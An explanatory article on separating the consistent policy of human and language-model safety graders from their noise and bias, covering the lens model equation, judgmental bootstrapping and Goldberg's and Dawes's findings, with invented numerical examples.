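# Modelling the consistent part of human and language model graders' judgements in safety evaluations

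## Policy, noise and bias in a grader's verdicts

A safety evaluation tests how a language model responds to requests that it perhaps should not fulfil. Evaluators give the model a fixed set of requests, some plainly harmful, some innocent and many in between. A grader then marks each response as safe or unsafe, or scores it for harmfulness. The grader may be a human rater, anyone from a hired contractor to a toxicologist, or a model judge, a second language model prompted or trained to do the marking. The share of unsafe responses informs decisions about whether to release a model, which of two versions to prefer and where to add safeguards.

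A grader sometimes gives the same response different scores on different occasions. In an invented example, a user writes that he has lost the key to his garden shed and asks how to open a particular brand of padlock. The model explains step by step how to shim the lock and adds a warning about other people's property. A language model judge scores the response for harmfulness from 0 to 10, with 6 or more counting as unsafe. Over five runs with identical instructions, it gives scores of 4, 6, 3, 7 and 5, labelling the response safe three times and unsafe twice. A human rater gives the response a 3, forgets it, and gives it a 7 three weeks later.

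Each of those seven records is a verdict, meaning one recorded judgement of one response, as a label or a score. Suppose the model judge scored the padlock response in thousands of independent runs and the average settled at 5. That average is the judge's systematic policy for this response. A verdict's noise is its difference from the policy, so the run that produced a 4 has noise of −1 and the run that produced a 7 has +2. Suppose also that a panel of experts studied the response and agreed on a 3, and that the evaluators take the panel's scores as correct. Scores or labels taken as correct are called reference labels. The judge's policy is two points above the panel's score, and this difference is its bias.

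"Bias" here means only that distance. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes bias as an average error from bias as a psychological mechanism that pushes a person towards some mistake. A grader can be biased in the first sense for a mundane reason, such as an instruction to treat every mention of locks as burglary.

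The three quantities add up:

score = correct value + bias + noise

The verdict of 7 is 3 + 2 + 2. The verdict of 3 is 3 + 2 − 2, which is right only because the noise on that run happened to cancel the bias. Nobody could tell this from that verdict alone. Kahneman likewise says in the interview that it makes no sense to attribute the error in a particular judgement to noise, because noise shows only in the statistics of many judgements.

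### How squared error splits

To see how much bias and noise each contribute, square the errors and average them. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling, and it penalises large misses more than small ones. For the five verdicts of the model judge, with a correct value of 3 and a policy of 5:

| Score | Error (score − 3) | Squared error | Noise (score − 5) | Squared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
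| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **2** | **6** | **0** | **2** |

The mean squared error is 6, the squared bias is 4, and the mean of the squared noise (its variance) is 2. The mean squared error always equals the sum of the other two. If b is the bias and e is the noise in one verdict, the squared error is (b + e)² = b² + 2be + e². The noise averages zero by definition, so the middle term also averages zero, leaving the squared bias plus the noise variance. Kahneman calls the equation both "completely trivial" and extremely important. He writes it as bias squared plus noise squared because his "noise" is the standard deviation, here about 1.4.

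Removing all the noise without changing the policy would reduce the mean squared error from 6 to 4. If the policy were corrected and the noise remained, the error would be 2. Which is the bigger problem depends on the grader. Kahneman suspects that in many situations it is noise, but his examples are underwriters and criminal judges, so his suspicion isn't evidence about safety graders.

Estimating noise requires only repeated verdicts on the same response, while estimating bias requires reference labels. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write that people can improve judgements without being able to verify them, provided they start by measuring the noise (quoted in Hai-Jew, 2023, *Book review*).

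She also quotes the three authors' restriction that the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgements, because an error presupposes a true value. This matters for safety work because the padlock response may not have a true harmfulness score in the sense that there is a true number of bankruptcies next year. A developer's written policy or a panel's verdict can stand in for the true value, and the equation then measures error relative to that stand-in. If a more cautious panel had settled on 5, the same judge would have zero bias and a mean squared error of 2. Its noise variance would be 2 under either panel. A dispute over what counts as safe therefore affects claims about a grader's bias but not claims about its noise.

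The same arithmetic works for plain labels if safe counts as 0 and unsafe as 1. Suppose the judge labels the padlock response unsafe in 40% of repeats, the same proportion as in the five runs. Its policy on the label scale is then 0.4, and since the correct label is 0, its bias is also 0.4. The noise variance of a yes-or-no verdict is p(1 − p), which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Squared bias plus noise variance is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, which equals the rate of wrong labels.

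The judge's average score of 5 is on the correct side of the cut-off, but 40% of its individual verdicts are wrong because its scores vary enough to cross it. In an evaluation with a thousand such responses, all of them safe, about 400 would be labelled unsafe. Adding more requests would not lower this error rate, since each added response of this kind has the same 40% chance of a wrong label.

### Severity, weighing and occasion

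So far the variation has come from one grader's repeated verdicts on the same response. Evaluations often use several graders, and differences between them also make verdicts vary. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide the variation into level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. The table below gives invented long-run averages for the model judge and the human rater on the padlock response and two others. Averaging over many repeats has removed the variation from run to run.

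| Grader | Padlock response | Advice on drug doses | Cruel joke | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Human rater | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The rater is harsher than the judge by two points on average, and this difference in overall severity is level noise. Severity isn't the only difference between them, because the gap varies across the three responses (0, 4 and 2 points). The rater treats drug doses as far more dangerous than the judge does, and padlocks as relatively less so, and would do the same next month. Such stable differences in how graders weigh cases are stable pattern noise. The departures from the two-point average (−2, +2 and 0) necessarily sum to zero, but Hai-Jew cites the book's warning that pattern errors still add to noise instead of cancelling, because the calculation squares them. Agreement on a single response is weak evidence that two graders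 are interchangeable, since these two agree on the padlock but differ on the other responses.

Occasion noise is the variation within one grader from one time to the next, as when a rater scores the same item 3 one day and 7 three weeks later. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. In people, the causes include mood, fatigue and the order in which information arrives. In a model judge, the usual cause is sampling. The model draws each piece of text from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different scores. A developer can switch sampling off so that the model always picks the most probable piece of text. This removes most of the variation, but the one remaining verdict may differ from the average of the sampled ones.

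From here on, "noise" means only occasion noise. Severity and weighing are stable, so they belong to the grader's systematic policy, and they are bias where they move it away from the correct value. Kahneman and his co-authors also count stable differences between judges as noise, because they are concerned with organisations such as insurers and court systems, which should decide a case the same way whichever judge receives it. Kahneman told Nesterak that this "system noise" is what really interests him. The aim here is to model one grader's policy, and a model that imitates a human rater will imitate her severity too.

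The difference in usage matters to anyone who carries figures over from the book. The book tentatively suggests that occasion noise is often only a small share of the total, so a large spread across a panel of raters is little guide to how much noise a model of any one rater could remove. The literature on model judges also uses the broad sense. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of automatic scoring in which three model judges rated translations, treats judge identity and sampling within a judge as separable components of noise, and reports that the amount of sampling noise varies by judge. In the terms used here, changing the judge changes the policy, and only the sampling is noise.

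There is some dispute about whether a group's variability splits so neatly into contributions from its members. In *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025) simulated a population of decision makers who take advice from people and algorithms. The variability across the population came from occasion noise in the environment, not from noise in the human advice. They conclude that noise audits of organisations may not be feasible. Their simulation concerns a group, but for one grader with repeated verdicts on the same response, the split into policy and noise follows from the definitions.

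### Replacing verdicts with predictions

If a grader has a stable policy and scatters around it, one can try to recover the policy from the record. Code each response that the grader has already marked for a handful of features, that is, properties from which one might predict the verdict. Does the response give steps? Does it name a product? Does it carry a warning? Then regress the past verdicts on the features, which means finding the weights that bring a weighted sum of the features as close as possible to the verdicts. The result is a fitted grader model. For the model judge it might read

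predicted score = 1 + 3 × (gives steps) + 2 × (names a product) − 1 × (carries a warning)

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The padlock response has all three, so its predicted score is 1 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 5, today and every other day. From then on the evaluators use the predictions in place of single verdicts, including for responses that the grader has never marked.

In this example the prediction matches the judge's policy exactly only by luck. If the judge reacts consistently to something the features leave out, such as a sneering tone, the model misses that part of the policy, and it remains unmodelled. The prediction is also two points above the panel's 3. Regression captures a grader's bad habits along with the sound ones, since both recur and both help to predict the verdicts. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes a team at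 a shooting arcade whose shots all land in one spot away from the bull's-eye, so that one would expect the next shot to land there too. A fitted grader model likewise predicts that the grader's consistent errors will recur.

The idea of modelling experts' judgements is about a century old and comes from research on corn judging. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) traces it to a 1917 study in which a researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn. Such ratings were then used to predict crop size. The experts agreed substantially with one another, and a statistical model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely, but the model had only a small correlation with the actual yield. It showed that the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear, a bias they shared and applied consistently. Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, built on this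 work in a 1923 article that proposed using linear models to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind", as quoted in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979).

Psychologists took up the idea decades later, when Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, described clinical judgement as a weighted sum of the judge's information. He had judges rate the intelligence of 100 persons from nine items of information, then rate the same profiles again several days later. For one judge, the weighted sum correlated .95 with the ratings, while the two sets of ratings correlated only .88 with each other. This can happen because the second set of ratings contains noise of its own, while the formula adds none.

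Hoffman called such a model "paramorphic" because it can reproduce a person's judgements without describing how the person reached them. He borrowed the term from mineralogy, where two minerals, such as calcite and aragonite, can have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures. One psychologist in Hoffman's paper explained that he read test scores in pairs and patterns, but a simple weighted sum predicted his judgements at least as well as a model built from his description.

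Hoffman wanted to describe judges, while Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a model of a judge could be more accurate than the judge. A clinician "has his days", Goldberg wrote, and boredom, fatigue and distraction make him judge identical cases differently. This scatter can only reduce accuracy, so a model that kept the clinician's strategy without the scatter might outperform him. Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists, and most were less accurate than the models of themselves. He called the ideas "hardly novel" and proposed the method only for situations without usable information on outcomes. Where such information exists, he thought one should fit the model to the outcomes rather than to the clinician's judgements. The equivalent for a safety evaluation would be to fit the model directly to reference labels, if there are enough of them.

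Goldberg also quoted a caution from Cronbach and Gleser, two specialists in psychological testing. A model built on several judges evens out their idiosyncrasies as well as their fluctuations, but if the judges share a misconception, as Hughes's corn experts did, the model will reproduce it.

The method is usually called judgmental bootstrapping. The psychologist Robyn Dawes coined "bootstrapping" for it, from the image of forecasters lifting themselves by their own bootstraps. Armstrong calls the name unfortunate because statisticians use it for drawing repeated samples from a data set to gauge how uncertain an estimate is. "Judgmental" was added to distinguish the two methods. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still use the longer name in the title of a forecasting paper, *Improving out-of-population prediction*. Other researchers call the same technique policy capturing.

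## When a model of a grader is more accurate than the grader

A fitted grader model gains accuracy by dropping the grader's noise and can lose accuracy by missing part of the grader's policy. Goldberg worked out when the gain exceeds the loss, using an equation that other psychologists had published in 1964. The equation comes from the lens model, psychologist Egon Brunswik's framework for studying judgement.

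### The two sides of the lens

One side of the lens represents the task and the other represents the person's judgement, and the Brunswik Society (2025) insists that understanding a judgement requires studying both. The information that connects the two sides consists of what psychologists call cues, which here are the features of a response. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), reviewing *Noise*, point out that researchers in Brunswik's tradition have studied the problems the book describes since 1955 but have rarely used the word "noise".

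Suppose a grader and an expert panel have both scored the same 500 responses, and evaluators have coded each response for the three features in the padlock example. Regressing the grader's scores on the features gives the fitted grader model. Regressing the panel's scores on the same features gives a second model, the reference model. The two might read

grader: 1 + 3 × (gives steps) + 2 × (names a product) − 1 × (carries a warning)

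panel: 1 + 4 × (gives steps) + 0 × (names a product) − 2 × (carries a warning)

For the padlock response, the grader model predicts 5 and the reference model predicts 3. Comparing the weights shows that the predictions differ because this grader penalises product names, which the panel ignores, and gives too little credit for warnings.

Neither model fits its scores perfectly, and the difference between a score and its prediction is called the residual. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). The lens model equation calculates the grader's validity, which is itself a correlation, from four other correlations involving the scores, predictions and residuals.

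| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| ra | The grader's validity: the correlation of the grader's scores with the reference scores | to be calculated |
| G | The match between the two models: the correlation of their predictions | .85 |
| Re | The predictability of the reference labels: the correlation of the reference model's predictions with the reference scores | .80 |
| Rs | The predictability of the grader: the correlation of the grader model's predictions with the grader's scores | .75 |
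| C | The correlation of the two sets of residuals | 0 or .3 |

C is the least intuitive of these. A response might list steps for making a poison that would not work. The features record only that it gives steps, so both models predict a high score. The panel's toxicologists see the mistake and score the response low. If the grader also sees the mistake and gives a low score, both residuals are negative. When this happens often, C is positive, because the grader is picking up valid information that the features leave out.

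Goldberg calls C the nonlinear component of accuracy, but nonlinearity is only one of the two sources that *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) names. The judge may combine the cues in a way that a weighted sum can't express, as would a grader who objects to a product name only when steps accompany it. The analyst may also have omitted a variable, as with the faulty poison recipe.

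### Deriving the equation

The lens model equation is

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

To derive it, first rescale the grader's scores and the reference scores so that each set has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This changes none of the correlations. Each score is still a prediction plus a residual:

grader's score = grader model's prediction + grader's residual

reference score = reference model's prediction + reference residual

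On this scale, the correlation between the two sets of scores is the average of their product. Multiplying out the right-hand sides gives four terms: the product of the two predictions, the product of the two residuals, and two terms that each multiply one model's prediction by the other's residual.

The two mixed products average zero. Ordinary least-squares regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every feature, because if the residuals still rose with some feature, a larger weight on that feature would have improved the fit. Both models' predictions are weighted sums of the same features, so each model's residuals are also uncorrelated with the other model's predictions.

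That leaves two products. The average product of two quantities with mean zero is their correlation times both standard deviations. The standard deviations of the predictions are Re and Rs, because a squared multiple correlation is the share of variance a regression accounts for. The residuals make up the rest of the variance, so their standard deviations are √(1−Re²) and √(1−Rs²). Writing G for the correlation of the predictions and C for the correlation of the residuals gives the equation.

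Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, call the result a mathematical identity. It holds for any grader, however the grader reaches verdicts, provided both regressions use the same features and responses, so it can't be evidence that a grader reaches verdicts by computing weighted sums.

Now replace the grader with her fitted model. The model predicts its own scores perfectly, so Rs becomes 1 and the second term drops out. The fitted model's validity is

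G·Re

Subtracting the grader's validity gives the model's advantage:

G·Re·(1−Rs) − C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

A model of a grader gains accuracy from making the predictable part of the grader's judgement perfectly consistent, but it loses any valid information in the residuals.

With the invented values and C = 0, the grader's validity is .85 × .80 × .75 = .51, and the fitted model's is .85 × .80 = .68. The fitted model is considerably more accurate than the grader, even though it learned only from the grader's scores. It is less accurate than the reference model, whose validity is .80, because it keeps the grader's mistaken weights.

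If C is .3, the second term of the equation is .3 × .60 × .66, or about .12. The grader's validity rises to .63 while the model's stays at .68, so the model's advantage shrinks from .17 to .05. The advantage is zero when C reaches .17 ÷ (.60 × .66), which is about .43. Above that, the grader is more accurate than the model.

Goldberg gives two limiting cases of the formula. If the features predict the correct answers perfectly (Re = 1), the grader can't gain accuracy by using anything else, so the model of any grader with positive validity is more accurate than the grader unless the features also predict her scores perfectly. As the grader becomes perfectly predictable (Rs approaching 1), the model's advantage shrinks to zero because its scores and hers become the same.

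A linear model of a grader can be more accurate than the grader even when the correct values don't depend linearly on the properties being judged. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour. The experimenters deliberately made the effect of each property depend on the others. By the end of training, one participant's judgements correlated .84 with the correct values, and a linear model of those judgements correlated .89. The model was more accurate even though it lost some of whatever the participant had learned about how the properties interact.

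### The residual is not all noise

The literature often calls Rs "consistency". Karelaia and Hogarth define it as the consistency with which the judge executes the decision rule, and Kaufmann and Wittmann use the same word. The term is misleading if read as repeatability. A rater who always marks down a sneering tone is perfectly repeatable in that respect, but her reaction lowers Rs if tone isn't among the features.

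The disagreement is partly over what counts as a policy. Naylor and Schenck, whom Goldberg quotes, defined a judge's policy as his regression equation. On that definition, any departure from the equation is a failure to follow the policy. If the policy is instead the grader's long-run average, the equation may capture only some of it.

Repeatability shows how much. If the noise is independent from one verdict to the next, the correlation between repeated verdicts equals the stable share of their variance. Suppose evaluators have estimated it from repeats at .75, numerically the same as Rs in the example. The variance of the grader's scores then splits as follows:

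| Part of the grader's scores | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that the fitted model captures | Rs² = .75² | .56 |
| Unmodelled policy | .75 − .56 | .19 |
| Noise | 1 − .75 | .25 |

The residual variance is .44, of which .25 is noise and .19 is policy that the model does not capture. Rs must be squared before it is compared with repeatability, because Rs correlates a noisy score with a noise-free prediction, whereas repeatability correlates two noisy scores. A model that captured this grader's whole policy would have an Rs of √.75, or about .87.

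Goldberg reports that for many clinical tasks a simple regression predicts a judge "at approximately the level of his own reliability". Such a regression can still miss part of the judge's stable variance. The grader in the example fits Goldberg's description exactly, yet the model misses a quarter of her stable variance (.19 out of .75). Hoffman's judge of intelligence is a better example of a nearly complete model. An Rs of .95 means that the model accounted for about .90 of the variance, and the judge's repeatability was .88. Allowing for error in the two estimates, this leaves little or no room for unmodelled policy.

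The fitted model discards both the grader's noise and her unmodelled policy. Removing the noise can only help on average, because noise that is independent of the case contains no information about the correct answer. Discarding the unmodelled policy helps only if little of it is valid. C comes entirely from the unmodelled policy, so the effect is easy to calculate. The middle column below gives the validity the grader would have without noise but with her whole policy, which is her validity divided by √.75. The average of many independent repeats of her grading would approach this validity.

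| C | Single verdict | Whole policy without noise | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .51 | .59 | .68 |
| .2 | .59 | .68 | .68 |
| .3 | .63 | .73 | .68 |
| .43 | .68 | .79 | .68 |

When C is zero, removing the noise raises the grader's accuracy from .51 to .59, and discarding the unmodelled policy raises it further to .68. Slightly more than half of the model's advantage therefore comes from dropping stable quirks that were unrelated to the panel's scores. Once C passes about .2, keeping the unmodelled policy improves accuracy, so the fitted model is less accurate than the grader's noise-free policy, though still more accurate than her single verdicts.

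If a language model judge's verdicts don't vary once sampling is off, its repeatability under that fixed prompt is 1. An Rs of .75 would then mean that all of the unexplained variance (.44) comes from consistent behaviour that the fitted model doesn't capture. A low Rs on its own is therefore not evidence that a judge is noisy. The fitted model might still be more accurate than a perfectly repeatable judge, but only by ignoring things the judge reliably reacts to.

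### Camerer's argument and its conditions

Without reference labels, evaluators can't calculate G, Re or C, so they need some other reason to expect an improvement. Camerer (1981) tried to supply one in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*. He linked the conditions for a model's success to data from many studies and to psychologically plausible relations among the terms. He concluded that modelling improves judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions", and that one could therefore apply it "blindly" where correct answers are missing or vague and be confident of an improvement.

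When a model is more accurate than the grader it was built from, its advantage seems to be slight. Even when C is zero, the advantage can't exceed G·Re·(1−Rs), and Armstrong notes that the evidence Camerer summarised showed a close correspondence between experts' predictions and those of their models, which means that Rs is high. If G is .85, Re is .80 and Rs is .95, the largest possible gain is about .03.

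"Almost any" is harder to accept. Setting the advantage to zero and solving for C gives the break-even point:

C = [G·Re ÷ √(1−Re²)] × √[(1−Rs) ÷ (1+Rs)]

The model wins if the actual C is below this value. How much room that leaves depends heavily on the task, as four invented cases with G = .85 show:

| Case | Re | Rs | Break-even C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | .80 | .75 | .43 |
| A more predictable grader | .80 | .95 | .18 |
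| Features that predict the reference labels poorly | .40 | .75 | .14 |
| Both | .40 | .95 | .06 |

Poor features put a model of a grader at a disadvantage because they leave more of the correct answer uncaptured by both models, and a competent grader may still recognise it. This is a concern when coding safety responses, because it is easy to record whether a response gives steps but much harder to record whether the steps would work, which may matter more to the panel.

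Karelaia and Hogarth collected studies covering 259 judgement tasks. C averaged .03 when experimenters gave people the cues and .13 when people had to identify the cues themselves, which suggests that they were using information the investigators hadn't recorded. For tasks with expert judges, the average was .17. A safety grader has to find what matters in free text, so she is closer to the second and third groups. In the worked example, the model would still be well ahead with a C of .13 or .17. If Re were .40, a C of .13 would remove nearly all of the model's advantage, and a C of .17 would make the grader slightly more accurate than the model.

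The low figure for tasks with given cues is also somewhat suspect. Many experimental papers reported no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero, which they thought reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data. If an experimenter creates the correct answers by adding a random number to a weighted sum of the cues, nothing outside the cues can help anyone predict those answers. With real responses, something outside the cues might help. Kaufmann and Wittmann object that Camerer's review included laboratory tasks, although the lens model tradition requires tasks to resemble the conditions in which people actually judge.

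The results across tasks support a weaker version of his claim. Karelaia and Hogarth grouped tasks by number of cues, by expertise and by setting, and in every category the models were more accurate than the judges on average. However, they calculated that advantage from the models' fit to past cases, and they caution that only a test on new cases can establish a model's validity. By my count, the human judges were also ahead in ten of the 39 individual results that Kaufmann and Wittmann list from medicine, business, education and psychology.

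The largest deficits, between .14 and .19, came from a study by Grebstein in which clinicians and students estimated IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests. It used only 30 profiles with ten cues each, so those figures are rough.

Camerer's conclusion also requires G to be positive, meaning that the grader's weights point broadly in the right direction. If G is −.2 in the worked example and C is zero, the grader's validity is −.12 and the model's is −.16, because the model applies the grader's wrong weights more consistently. Armstrong gives the example of academic reviewers, who in several experiments were biased against surprising and important findings. He writes that researchers with such findings should hope that the reviewing system is unreliable. A safety grader might similarly treat any mention of a weapon as harmful and mark down careful refusals that name the weapon. She could have a positive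 G over the whole evaluation but a negative one among refusals, where her fitted model would be less accurate than she is.

When the grader is competent and the features are well chosen, it is reasonable to expect a small improvement by default. This should still be checked each time the method is applied, because a modest set of reference labels is enough to compare the model's validity directly with the grader's.

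### When verdicts are binary

Many safety evaluations record only "safe" or "unsafe". If one codes these as 0 and 1 and fits both models by ordinary regression, the lens model equation still holds exactly, because its derivation does not require a graded scale. However, several of its terms become harder to interpret.

Severity complicates the comparison. Adding two points to every score doesn't change a grader's validity, because a constant shift doesn't change a correlation. With labels, however, severity does lower validity. Suppose the panel labels 100 of 1,000 responses unsafe, and a severe grader flags all 100 plus 300 others. She has missed none of the unsafe responses, but her labels correlate only .41 with the panel's, which is the highest correlation possible for a grader who flags 400 responses. Goldberg avoided this problem in his study of psychiatric diagnosis. The correct diagnoses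 were binary, but the clinicians rated each patient on a graded scale with a fixed distribution, so their differing assumptions about how common psychosis was did not affect the comparison.

Binary labels can also make C large when the grader knows nothing beyond the features. Take a single feature, the number of risky elements in a response, and equal numbers of responses with 0, 1, 2 and 3 of them. The panel labels a response unsafe if it has two or more, and the grader follows the same rule without fail. A straight line can't reproduce that jump:

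| Risky elements | Panel's and grader's label | Regression prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −.1 | .1 |
| 1 | 0 | .3 | −.3 |
| 2 | 1 | .7 | .3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.1 | −.1 |

The panel and the grader have identical residuals, so C is 1. If predictions above .5 count as unsafe, the fitted model labels every response correctly. Its validity is still only .89, compared with 1 for the grader, because its predictions rise along a straight line while the panel's judgements jump from safe to unsafe in a single step.

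The advantage formula therefore no longer applies once predictions are cut into labels. Cutting removes the noise by giving each case the label the grader favours, whether or not that label is correct. If the policy is 0.4 on the label scale for each of the thousand safe responses like the padlock one, a fitted model that predicts 0.4, with a cut-off at 0.5, labels them all safe and avoids the 400 or so errors that single verdicts would make. If the policy and the prediction were 0.6, single verdicts would be wrong about 600 times and the model would be wrong all thousand times.

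An analyst can replace the straight line with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve and keeps predictions between 0 and 1. This usually suits binary verdicts better, but one model's residuals may then correlate with the other model's predictions. The mixed products in the derivation then no longer have to average zero, so the equation becomes an approximation. It is simpler to compare the model's labels and the grader's labels with the reference labels on responses not used in the fitting.

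That comparison should count missed harms and false alarms separately. Karelaia and Hogarth observe that the lens model's correlations implicitly penalise errors in both directions equally, which may be inappropriate outside the laboratory. An evaluator who worries more about missed harms than false alarms can lower the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3. The padlock response, still predicted at 0.4, is then always classed as unsafe.

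## What happened when human experts were replaced by models of themselves

### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg tested his argument on a task that clinicians thought a weighted sum would do badly. In the mid-1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl had asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their profiles on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that gives separate scores for depression, paranoia and other traits. In the diagnostic terms of the time, both groups were disturbed, but only psychotic patients had lost contact with reality. Clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered because the meaning of a high score on one scale depended on the others. Meehl picked the task for this reason, writing that adding up single scales "should theoretically be a very poor substitute" for reading the pattern.

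Each clinician rated the same 861 profiles on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Each profile consisted of 11 scale scores. Goldberg treated the hospitals' diagnoses, 47% of which were psychosis, as correct. He fitted a model to each clinician's ratings without using the diagnoses, then compared the model's validity with the clinician's.

| Source of the scores | Validity |
|---|---|
| Regression fitted to the diagnoses themselves | .46 |
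| Most accurate model of a clinician | .43 |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Typical model of a clinician (mean) | .31 |
| Typical clinician (mean) | .28 |
| Least accurate model of a clinician | .16 |
| Least accurate clinician | .14 |

Twenty-five of the 29 fitted models (86%) were more accurate than their clinicians. (Dawes later put the count at 26, but Goldberg's table has 25.) The margins were small, with a largest gain of .07 and a largest loss of .01.

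All 29 comparisons use the same patients and diagnoses, so the results generalise better to other clinicians rating these patients than to other patients. The profiles came from seven hospitals and clinics, and the results were less uniform when Goldberg analysed each sample separately. The typical model was ahead in five of the seven samples, and its advantage ranged from .10 in a sample of 42 patients to −.07 in a sample of 181.

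The lens model equation explains the overall gain. The typical clinician had an Rs of .77 and a C of .08. Given Goldberg's other values, C would have had to be about .13 to cancel the benefit of perfect consistency.

A model fitted to few cases fits some of the clinician's noise along with the policy, so Goldberg also tested the models on profiles he had not used to fit them. When he fitted them on half of the profiles, 86% still outperformed their clinicians on the other half. The share fell to 79% when he used a seventh of the profiles for fitting (123) and to 72% when he used a tenth (86). He repeated the test on the 200 profiles from the setting where the clinicians had been most accurate. When fitted on all 200, every model outperformed its clinician. When fitted on 33, or three profiles for each weight, only 62% did so on the rest, and the average gain shrank from .05 to .01. An evaluator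 who fits a model to only a few dozen of a grader's verdicts could likewise lose most of the benefit.

Averaging the clinicians worked better than modelling them one at a time. The average of all 29 ratings had a validity of .35, and modelling that average lowered it to .33. Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency, since Rs was .89 for the average rating. It had also raised C to .13, perhaps because the clinicians shared some valid knowledge that was easier to detect once their individual quirks cancelled out. With so little inconsistency left to remove, a C of about .09 was enough to eliminate the model's advantage.

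The drawback is that every clinician has to rate every case. Where that is too expensive, Goldberg suggests modelling the clinicians' average rating, or the one clinician who agrees with it most. He found no dependable way to identify the best clinician without the diagnoses. In particular, Rs was unrelated to accuracy, so the fact that a simple model predicts a safety grader's verdicts well is a poor reason for choosing that grader.

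### Random and equal weights

Goldberg's result seemed to show that regression can separate a clinician's expertise from their inconsistency. Dawes argued the same in 1971, after finding the same effect in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. He wrote that if a decision maker follows valid principles but follows them poorly, a model will extract the principles. Dawes retracted this a year later, writing "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972).

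Dawes had worried that any linear formula might work, even one that wasn't based on an expert's judgements. He had a research assistant draw random weights from a bell curve and ignore their signs. Each feature had already been scaled so that a higher value pointed towards the outcome being predicted, so the random formulas had the right signs but were otherwise arbitrary. The assistant built 10,000 of them for each dataset. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan published the results in 1974, and Dawes reprinted them in 1979. All the figures are validities, and those for judges, their models and random formulas are averages.

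| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
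| Yntema and Torgerson's shapes | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

The table is consistent with Goldberg's finding, since the models of the judges were more accurate than the judges in every row, but it casts doubt on the explanation. Random weights were more accurate than the judges' models in three rows and less accurate in two, and equal weights were more accurate in all five. A formula with random weights is perfectly consistent, as a model of a judge is, and differs from it only in the weights. If the judges' weights had contained much expertise beyond their signs, the judges' models should have been clearly the most accurate.

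The evidence is weaker than five rows suggest. The two rows on grades concern the same 90 students, judged by two groups of people. In the row on faculty ratings, the admissions committee's figure is based on only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. And .51 is the average of 10,000 random formulas, some of which must have been much worse. Even so, equal weights, which don't have to be picked at random, had the advantage every time.

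Weights matter so little because formulas with quite different weights can produce very similar scores. Suppose two features, X and Y, are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The outputs of the formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate .80. If X and Y correlate .5 with each other, as features of real cases often do to some extent, the outputs correlate .93. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" to describe how little accuracy changes as the weights vary near their best values. He also works through an example with a single feature that correlates .71 with the outcome. The best weight gives a mean squared error of about .50, and a weight that is off by .3 in either direction raises the error only to about .59.

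Equal weights do better than the average random formula as a matter of arithmetic. Averaging the outputs of all the random formulas gives, in effect, the equal-weights formula. The average keeps what the formulas have in common and shrinks their differences, so it correlates more highly with the outcome than they do on average. In the same way, averaging the judgements of Goldberg's 29 clinicians raised the correlation from .28 to .35.

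In 1972 Dawes wrote that the success of modelling judges "may" be just another case of linear formulas being more accurate than people, but he admitted that he was not quite ready to give up the older idea that a model distils an expert's essence. He and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add", and by 1979 he had concluded that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it.

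Einhorn studied doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival when Einhorn put them into a regression. A model of the overall ratings would have been useless for predicting survival, because the doctors had no valid way of weighing the features for it to recover. If safety graders are like these doctors, they can help most by carefully recording what a response contains.

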